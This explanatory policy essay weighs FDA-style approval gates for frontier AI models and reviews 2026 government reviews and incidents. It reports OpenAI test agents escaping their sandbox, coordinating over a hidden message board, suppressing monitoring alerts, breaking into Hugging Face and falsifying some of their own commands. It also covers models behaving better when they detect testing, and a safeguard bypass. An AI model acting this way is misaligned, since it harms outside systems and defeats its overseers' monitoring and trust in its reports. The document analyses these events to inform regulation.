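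The FDA at first denied that patients were missing anything valuable, then retracted the denial in 1974. But one of the British drugs that Peltzman cited against the agency at a Senate hearing was practolol, a heart drug. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975 because it had damaged patients' eyes and blinded some of them.

### Dangers that emerged after approval

Trials before approval are too small to find rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients taking the drug will include no such injury.

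In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of nearly 12 years, 71 of them, or 32%, had a new safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act or the maker to withdraw the product. The 123 problems led to three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the strongest kind on a label) and 59 safety alerts. For half of the affected products, the first problem emerged more than four years after approval.

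The study is evidence that approval is an estimate that regulators need to keep revising. The 32% figure is not the FDA's error rate. Most of these drugs stayed on sale because their benefits still outweighed the newly found risks, and the late warnings also show that someone was still monitoring the drugs after approval.

Vioxx shows how much harm an approved drug can do. The FDA approved the painkiller in 1999. The following year, a trial with about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA had no power to order a new warning, so it negotiated with Merck, and the label changed only in April 2002. In September 2004 another trial found that Vioxx nearly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo,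 and Merck withdrew it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate extrapolates from the patients of one health care organisation, but even if it were ten times too high, Vioxx would have caused at least 8,800 extra cases.

Heart attacks are common, so no doctor could have recognised the problem from a few patients. Detecting it took controlled trials. Merck ran both trials to support new claims for the drug, which would have needed the FDA's agreement. The approval requirement was therefore still producing information five years after the drug was approved, but by then the agency had lost most of its power to act on it. AI Now considers this a general weakness of the FDA, whose influence is greatest just before a product enters the market and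 drops sharply afterwards. In 2007, Congress gave the agency power to order safety studies and label changes.

Accelerated approval leaves more of the evidence to be gathered in this weaker period. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises to confirm later that patients benefit. More than one in ten new drugs have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022. Patients with few other options can get a drug years earlier, but once it is on sale the company has less reason to quickly finish a trial that might end its sales.

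The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab did even more damage to the FDA's reputation. The agency approved it in 2021 because it removed protein deposits from the brain, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the trials showed it was effective. The company had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial, but it abandoned the drug in 2024. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* groups this case with three others and casts doubt on whether the FDA can be relied on to act when new evidence emerges. Since the end of 2022, the agency has been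 able to require that the confirmatory trial begin before it approves the drug. That seems like the right fix, because the agency can make this demand while the company still needs its approval.

### Products under lighter rules

The FDA's weaker rules for many other products give some idea of what happens without a full gate. Under a 1976 law, the riskiest medical devices need evidence of safety and effectiveness, much as drugs do. Most moderate-risk devices instead reach the market by clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a claim of equivalence and 1,200 hours on a full application.

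When each new product is approved as equivalent to an earlier one, small differences can add up. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal hip implant used in about 93,000 patients worldwide, after roughly one in eight recipients had needed another operation within five years. DePuy had obtained clearance for the main American version without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh et al., 2013) traced the claim of equivalence back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Each step might have looked small, but nobody had tested the final combination. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months could build a similar chain by comparing each model only with the one before it.

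The overall record of clearance is harder to judge. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that could seriously injure or kill, and found that 71% of the devices had come through clearance and 19% through full approval. These shares don't show that a cleared device is more likely to fail, because far more devices come through clearance than through full approval. But many of the recalled devices could seriously injure or kill people when they malfunctioned, even though the FDA had classed them as moderate risks.

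Dietary supplements have the lightest rules. In 1976 Congress barred the FDA from limiting their potency, according to *Part III* of the FDA's official history, and a 1994 law left the agency to prove that a supplement is dangerous rather than requiring the seller to prove it safe. Sellers of pills containing ephedra, a herbal stimulant, therefore needed no approval. Metabolife, a leading brand, had received more than 13,000 complaints about side effects before it gave them to the FDA in 2002. The agency banned ephedra supplements in 2004, seven years after it first proposed restrictions. Most supplements are much less dangerous than most drugs, so a light rule may still be sensible for them, but it meant that the FDA learned about the dangerous ones after customers had been hurt.

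### Who gets blamed, and who pushes back

Drug regulators can expect more blame for approving a bad drug than for rejecting a good one, even if the rejection kills more people. Patients injured by a bad drug can be identified, and they have doctors and often lawyers, while people who die because a good drug has not yet been approved usually never learn that it existed.

Congress used to reinforce this. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find one hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticised approvals were so frequent that his staff had not tried to count them. Seidman adds that the agency used outside committees partly to spread responsibility, as one official openly admitted.

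AIDS changed the balance because patients knew they were dying and knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988, according to Econlib, a large group of activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" The FDA introduced accelerated approval within four years. Patient groups have pressed for quick decisions ever since, usually with support from the company that makes the drug.

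The FDA's funding pushes it in the same direction. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency commits to deadlines in return. Meadows says that the law allowed a 60% increase in review staff. Danzon and Keuffel report that fees covered 53% of the cost of processing applications by 2004. The fees solved a problem, since a slow agency harms patients as well as companies, and Mulligan cites research that found large gains for consumers with little loss of safety. But Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its terms with the industry. AI Now warns that these companies gain leverage over the agency because it has to account to them for its budget.

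Deadlines may also affect judgement. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs the FDA approved in those months had more than five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and more than four times the odds of a new boxed warning, compared with drugs it approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them was very imprecise. FDA staff then found errors in the data, and the corrected results, published later that year, were weaker.

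Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their own sample, where products that the FDA approved close to a deadline had safety problems at nearly twice the rate of others. Officials may have rushed, or difficult applications may both take all the time available and lead to more safety problems. The second explanation is probably part of the reason, because products with the quickest reviews, under 200 days, had fewer problems than average. Either way, a regulator with a deadline needs to be allowed to say that it is still unsure.

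The balance of blame could be quite different for frontier models. A hospital that loses its network to an attacker may never find out which model the attacker used, so the harm from a false approval might never be traced to it. But a developer whose model the government has held back knows what it has lost and can tell investors, customers and Congress. An AI regulator that depended on fees from a handful of such companies would hear constantly about losses from delay, but might learn about its worst approvals only after a catastrophe.

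## Building an approval gate for frontier models

The FDA can run an approval gate because a drug is a fixed molecule, most of the ways it can hurt people are familiar, and the agency employs specialists who can check a company's results. A legislature can't create the same conditions for frontier models just by passing a law. A gate for these models would need at least six things:

- a clear definition of what needs approval
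- a test with a pass mark
- an examiner who is competent to run the test or check it
- a deadline for the decision
- written reasons for a refusal
- a way to appeal

Without the first three, an approval is weak evidence that a model is safe. Without the last three, a developer can't plan a release, fix the fault or correct an official's mistake. US officials had few of these things in place when they held back models from two companies in the summer of 2026. China has had several of them since its registration rule began in 2023, but its officials look mainly for forbidden speech.

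### What needs approval

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval is possible for drugs because officials can identify the product and the company, measure the likely harms and check whether the company has run the tests. Selling a new drug in secret is also hard, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but think better tests and experience with lighter rules could change that.

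Unlike a drug molecule, which stays the same after approval, a model changes whenever someone trains it further. Connecting it to other software can also expand its abilities without changing the model itself. If every change needed approval, the regulator would receive more applications than it could handle. If only newly trained models needed it, a developer could get a weak version approved and then improve it. Carpenter and Ezell add that officials can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same pill, whereas a finding about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

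Two products can also share one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about hacking. It gave a small number of trusted organisations access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. A gate that judged only the underlying model would have to treat the two products alike, although the public one was much harder to misuse.

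The regulator should probably approve a model for use with a stated set of safeguards by a stated group of users. The developer would then need a new approval to weaken the safeguards, extend access beyond that group or make the model much more capable, but not to fix a fault. If anyone can download the model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the regulator would have to judge the model as if it had none.

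A company that offers a model to customers may not have built it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such companies can change how risky a model is, for instance by monitoring its users well or badly, but often lack the expertise and inside information to test it. The developer is therefore the better applicant, at least for dangers that come from the model itself.

Some conditions look more favourable. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, and the cost of training frontier models keeps their number small. Training also uses so much computing power that the owners of data centres could report it to the government. Cheaper training methods would weaken both advantages, and a national gate can't stop a laboratory abroad. But countries don't always compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once had looser drug standards than the United States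 and moved towards the American ones.

### A design borrowed from aircraft

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, offers a detailed design for such a gate, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It covers any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computation, and it has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and forecasts how its capabilities will develop. The regulator authorises the training once it has verified the agreed safety and security measures.
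2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements that the finished model must meet. The developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card with the conditions for using it and the safety measures that the developer must maintain.

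The second step is the best part of the design. It settles the requirements before anyone has the final results, like the standard fixed in advance that did well in Henry and Ottaviani's model. The regulator also sees the plan, so the developer can't choose a weak test without the regulator noticing. The forecasts are useful because if a model turns out far more capable than its developer predicted, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand its own training process well.

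The card partly solves the problem of defining the product, because approval under it applies to a model in particular conditions. But the regulator would have to enforce those conditions, and the FDA's experience with overdue confirmatory trials shows how hard enforcement is once a product is on sale.

Salvador calls the FAA's process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two deaths since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. Certification is only part of the reason, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and crash investigations also keep passengers safe. The figure also leaves out crashes abroad. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after letting Boeing's own staff do much of the checking, and two of the planes crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia within two years, killing 346 people. Like DePuy's hip implant, the plane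 was a variation on earlier products, but Boeing had added new flight-control software.

Aircraft requirements can also be precise. A wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Nobody can yet write an equally precise rule for how much a model may help someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Salvador accepts this and identifies five main challenges, two of which are compiling a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. The others are developers who use a model without permission, a computation threshold that covers the wrong models, and delays to useful products. Salvador's most urgent recommendations are therefore preparations for a later gate, namely improving the tests, starting to define what makes a model ready for release, and getting better at tracking computing power.

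### How many mistakes a good test makes

Carpenter and Ezell think testing may be the greatest obstacle to an approval gate. Some dangers have probabilities that nobody can estimate, and others may not have occurred to anyone. They compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. People who try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined.

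Even when everyone knows what to look for, a test misclassifies some models. Suppose developers submit 40 models and four of them are dangerous. The table shows how three hypothetical tests would sort them on average.

| Test | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models passed | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
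| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 5% | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 10.8 |

The chance that an approved model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2% with the first test, but only to between 5% and 6% with the second. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, which lowers the catch rate.

The regulator may not notice the difference, because it would approve 35 models with the first test and about 36 with the second. To find out how good the test is, the regulator would need to try it on models it already knows are dangerous.

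The third test is a stricter version of the first. It stops another 0.6 dangerous models but also blocks nine more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if letting a dangerous model through is at least 15 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. For help with a biological weapon, the ratio is surely higher. For hacking it is less certain, because blocking a model also prevents defenders from using it to find and repair flaws. A regulator should therefore set a separate pass mark for each danger.

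Appeals are needed because a test blocks some harmless models. Under the first test, more than a third of the blocked models are harmless. If only one model in 40 were dangerous, that share would rise to about 70%.

To appeal, a developer should have to show what was wrong with the test or what it has changed in the model, not simply retake the same test. If the first test's errors are random and developers can resubmit their models unchanged, a fifth of the blocked dangerous models will pass the second time, raising the number that get through from 0.8 to 1.44.

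### The US order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, so it was in effect running its own approval gate.

The White House was meanwhile planning a government review. Some officials publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but both the May draft of the executive order and the final text ruled out licensing. President Trump pulled the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competing with China. The draft had reportedly asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release, and the order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive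 Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) recounts.

Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The table compares the order's text with the six things a gate needs.

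| What a gate needs | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Definition of what needs approval | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Test with a pass mark | A classified test to decide which models to examine, but no result that stops a release |
| Competent examiner | The NSA, in consultation with other agencies |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days, if the developer takes part |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
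| Appeal | None, and the order creates no enforceable rights |

The lack of a pass mark or an appeal makes sense in theory, because nobody can refuse permission under a voluntary review. A larger gap is that the test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a dangerous biological virus might never qualify for examination.

The order still lets officials see a dangerous model before most other outsiders do, and lets the companies that run hospitals, banks and power supplies use it to find their own weaknesses first. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Although the order is voluntary in form, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) sees significant institutional machinery behind it.

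Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected to how much the order still allows companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Arnold & Porter, another law firm, noted that the order does not specify what would happen to a developer that refused to take part. Within weeks, the government showed that it could restrict a release without using the order.

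### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar any foreign national, including those Anthropic employed, from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

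The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only spoken evidence.

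Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and reports that several less capable ones found the same flaws and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the directive was a false rejection, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and a bypass found so soon after release gave officials some reason to fear that a more serious one would follow.

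The suspension also led Anthropic to build a new safeguard that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The safeguard raises more false alarms during ordinary programming, and a regulator faces the same trade-off when it makes a test stricter. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help with the testing.

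The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the terms in the commerce secretary's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic was operating under something like a conditional licence, although Congress had never created such a licence.

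While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the first group had 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

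OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, which was legally true, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight. It also said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing agency, so his company's complaint was about how the government was handling approval, not necessarily about approval itself.

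Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. The government asked for the limit anyway, so it was either applying a stricter standard or waiting to check the result.

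Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. General release followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch began. That delay was far shorter than the FDA's six-month target for an urgent drug, and trusted partners could use the model in the meantime. A formal gate could also allow limited release, which would give an unsure official an alternative to approving a model for everyone or for nobody.

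Critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the delays. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said the informal system had no consistent rules and no firm limits on the state's power. Officials could use such a system to reward friendly companies or punish critical ones, and a company treated unfairly could not appeal.

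Outsiders learned very little from either review. The public doesn't know what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet before its release, or what would have held it back. The next developer therefore can't prepare for the same review, and researchers can't judge how good it was. Anthropic, despite its complaint, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills in Congress would create such a power.

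### What to keep secret

The agencies had until 1 August to design the classified test and the voluntary framework around it. The government didn't publish the framework. In August, members of Congress also began asking why the federal centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them without making it any safer. A hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the choice of questions may reveal what the intelligence agencies know about foreign attackers. Developers also have trade secrets, and they will show officials more if they trust the officials not to leak them.

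These reasons don't justify secrecy about the rules. A driving examiner doesn't announce the route, but everyone knows which mistakes lead to failure. The government could publish which dangers it tests for, how much extra help a model may give an attacker, who decides and how long they have. After each decision, it could publish a short statement with the dangerous details removed and give the developer a fuller one. A developer that knows what officials found can correct an error or repair a fault, even if it has to keep the details confidential.

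Appeals can work in secret too. A small panel of specialists with security clearance, who took no part in the first decision, could examine the classified evidence. It would need to work within days or weeks, because a frontier model can lose its lead in a few months. A model suspected of being dangerous should normally stay off the market while the panel decides, since nobody can undo a release of weights.

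### The examiner

The US government's main civilian tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government fired a new director in April, days after he started, and his successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of CAISSI's parent institute was still filling in as director.

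The centre's budget is small compared with the work. OpenAI said it used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. If an hour costs $2, repeating that search for a single model would cost $1.4 million, a seventh of the centre's annual budget. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Overseeing a handful of AI developers takes far fewer examiners, but they have to be good enough to find what the developers' own staff missed.

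The centre is also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, says three senior officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

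One practical argument for the arrangement is that the same two advisers' offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and testers are more useful if the people making such requests listen to them. Supporters also told the AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A White House that disliked a company could also press the testers to find a problem.

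Outsiders have no good way to tell whether either has happened. Anthropic wrote in June that the centre's researchers had tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account may well be accurate, but the public has heard it only from the company whose product was under review. An examiner can work closely with the White House and still be credible if it publishes its conclusions and its head has a fixed term. In November the centre had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its research.

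### China's registration rule

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. Research and internal use are exempt. The government calls the registration a filing, not a licence, but a company can't lawfully launch such a service without it.

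The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. An approval gate for AI can therefore handle hundreds of products without stopping an industry. The agency discloses which services it accepts but not which it rejects, so outsiders cannot work out how often it rejects a harmless one.

The rule works partly because it has a pass mark. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, ethnic discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

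The standard also requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. A test for dangerous capabilities could likewise require safeguards to let most legitimate work through.

But the Chinese test measures how a model answers an ordinary user, which is much easier than finding out what it could do for a determined attacker. A model could answer every question about politics perfectly and still be able to break into a power company's network. The standard lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves as risks companies should pay attention to, but it sets no pass mark for any of them.

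## Choosing when the duties begin and end

The White House review and China's registration rule both apply just before outsiders get access to a model. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and perhaps used it in-house for months. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of a break-in at another company during a test. No approval gate at release would have covered that model.

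### Six stages in a model's life

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Early signs of dangerous skills and of cheating | Theft of the weights; a model that reaches outside systems |
| Testing | The most the model can do with its safeguards off | Escape from the test; a test too weak to find a danger |
| Internal use | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Damage to the developer's own systems; misuse by staff |
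| Limited release | How skilled outsiders get around the safeguards | Leaks or misuse by a trusted user |
| General release | Rare failures, and what criminals attempt | Misuse on a large scale, permanent if the weights are public |
| Later modification | Whether the old test results still hold | New skills or weaker safeguards that nobody has tested |

Developers learn more about a model at each stage, but they have fewer ways to undo a mistake. Before training, an official has little more than a forecast. At release, the official has test results, but the model may already have done harm. The stages also overlap, because developers keep testing and changing models that are already on sale.

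Internal use is easy to overlook because it has no customers. In October OpenAI reported that agents at work inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's lawsuit, as Boone (2026) recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. (An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task on its own with software tools.)

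### When older rules take effect

The FDA's control over a new drug starts well before sale. A company can test the drug on animals without asking the agency, but before the first human trial it must file the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial, then wait 30 days. The trial can then begin unless the FDA has imposed a clinical hold, and the agency can also impose a hold at any later point to stop the trial. *Investigational New Drug Applications* (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016) found that the FDA had put about 9% of one year's applications on hold.

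The FDA can therefore block a drug's human trials before they begin, but the company needs a full licence before it can sell the drug. This makes sense because a first trial exposes a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk, while a launch can expose millions of people. During trials the company must report unexpected serious reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. The FDA therefore learns of some dangers years before it decides whether to allow sales.

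A drug first puts people outside the company at risk when a trial begins. A frontier model can do so during training if it can run programs on a machine with any route to the internet, and the people it puts at risk, unlike trial participants, have not volunteered. The case for an early check is therefore at least as good for models with strong hacking skills as it is for drugs.

Reporting continues after a drug is approved, but many adverse reactions are never reported. Drug companies must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, while American doctors are not required to report them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that 94% of reactions went unreported in the median study. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015)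 found that companies sent the FDA about a tenth of their 15-day reports late, and that reports of deaths were more likely to be late than others. Companies may have deliberately delayed reporting deaths, or deaths may take longer to investigate.

An AI developer that runs its models on its own computers can search its records for misuse, whereas a drug company can't watch patients at home. If people have downloaded the weights, however, the developer can't see how they use the model, and reporting depends on victims.

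Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report events such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, has a much shorter deadline, usually four business days. Since December 2023, companies have also had to use it to report material cyber incidents. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, though the company must not delay that decision unreasonably.

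Companies had probably hidden some of their worst attacks before this rule. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month an attack was discovered if the company had withheld it, against 0.7% if the company had disclosed it. A December 2024 review by the law firm Paul Hastings found that companies reported 60% more incidents after the rule took effect, but fewer than one filing in ten described the material effects. Some companies filed before they had decided whether an incident was material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to put such reports under a different heading, so that investors could spot the material incidents.

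A short deadline seems to produce more reports but with little detail, so a law also needs a later deadline for the full account. The cyber rule is also limited to attacks that affect a company's own systems, so it would not require even a listed developer to report harm that its agents did only to somebody else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that asks models to turn software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced the models' safeguards to find out the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

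| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another, and one reaches the internet | One team at OpenAI, by late May |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload a shared service; staff repair it and restart the tests | OpenAI's security staff, who don't realise that agents have been cooperating |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
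| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops an unknown intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | Everyone |

OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

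Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents refused to join the attack, but about 700 took part, many after recognising that it was outside their task.

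The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Most could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had falsified some of their own commands, always on a small scale.

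OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later the public had a better explanation, partly because outsiders had read the agents' reasoning. But that inquiry focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, left out the earlier events in training, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read a huge volume of records.

Accounts differ on who discovered the agents. OpenAI says its own security team did. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has claimed it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. By OpenAI's dates, the alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

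The known damage at Hugging Face was modest, though the agents had enough access to do far more. According to Xinhua, they reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

### Two pauses and a lawsuit

OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack, and in August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. The company now requires monitoring of its models' reasoning in training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

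These measures weren't enough. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI set up these approval gates itself and can change them whenever it likes.

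California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of the month. In November the state sued under the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. It argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that the company's testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A public-interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

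A state official said the break-in had not met SB 53's threshold for a report. One reason, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, is that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion may not apply, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking. Since some agents falsified their own records, California could have argued that the July events counted as a model deceiving its developer. But it would have struggled to show that such limited falsification raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to require a report.

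The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published safety framework, breaking them would also breach SB 53. But the act's fines are small, and the state mainly wants a court to make the company change how it tests its models.

But the lawsuit could discourage openness. OpenAI invited outside investigators and published a long account, and the state is now suing it partly over what it has admitted. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware while drafting that their inquiry might deter developers from inviting outsiders in future. If the law required every developer to monitor its tests and report escapes, a company that did so would not stand out.

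### Break-ins by Claude models

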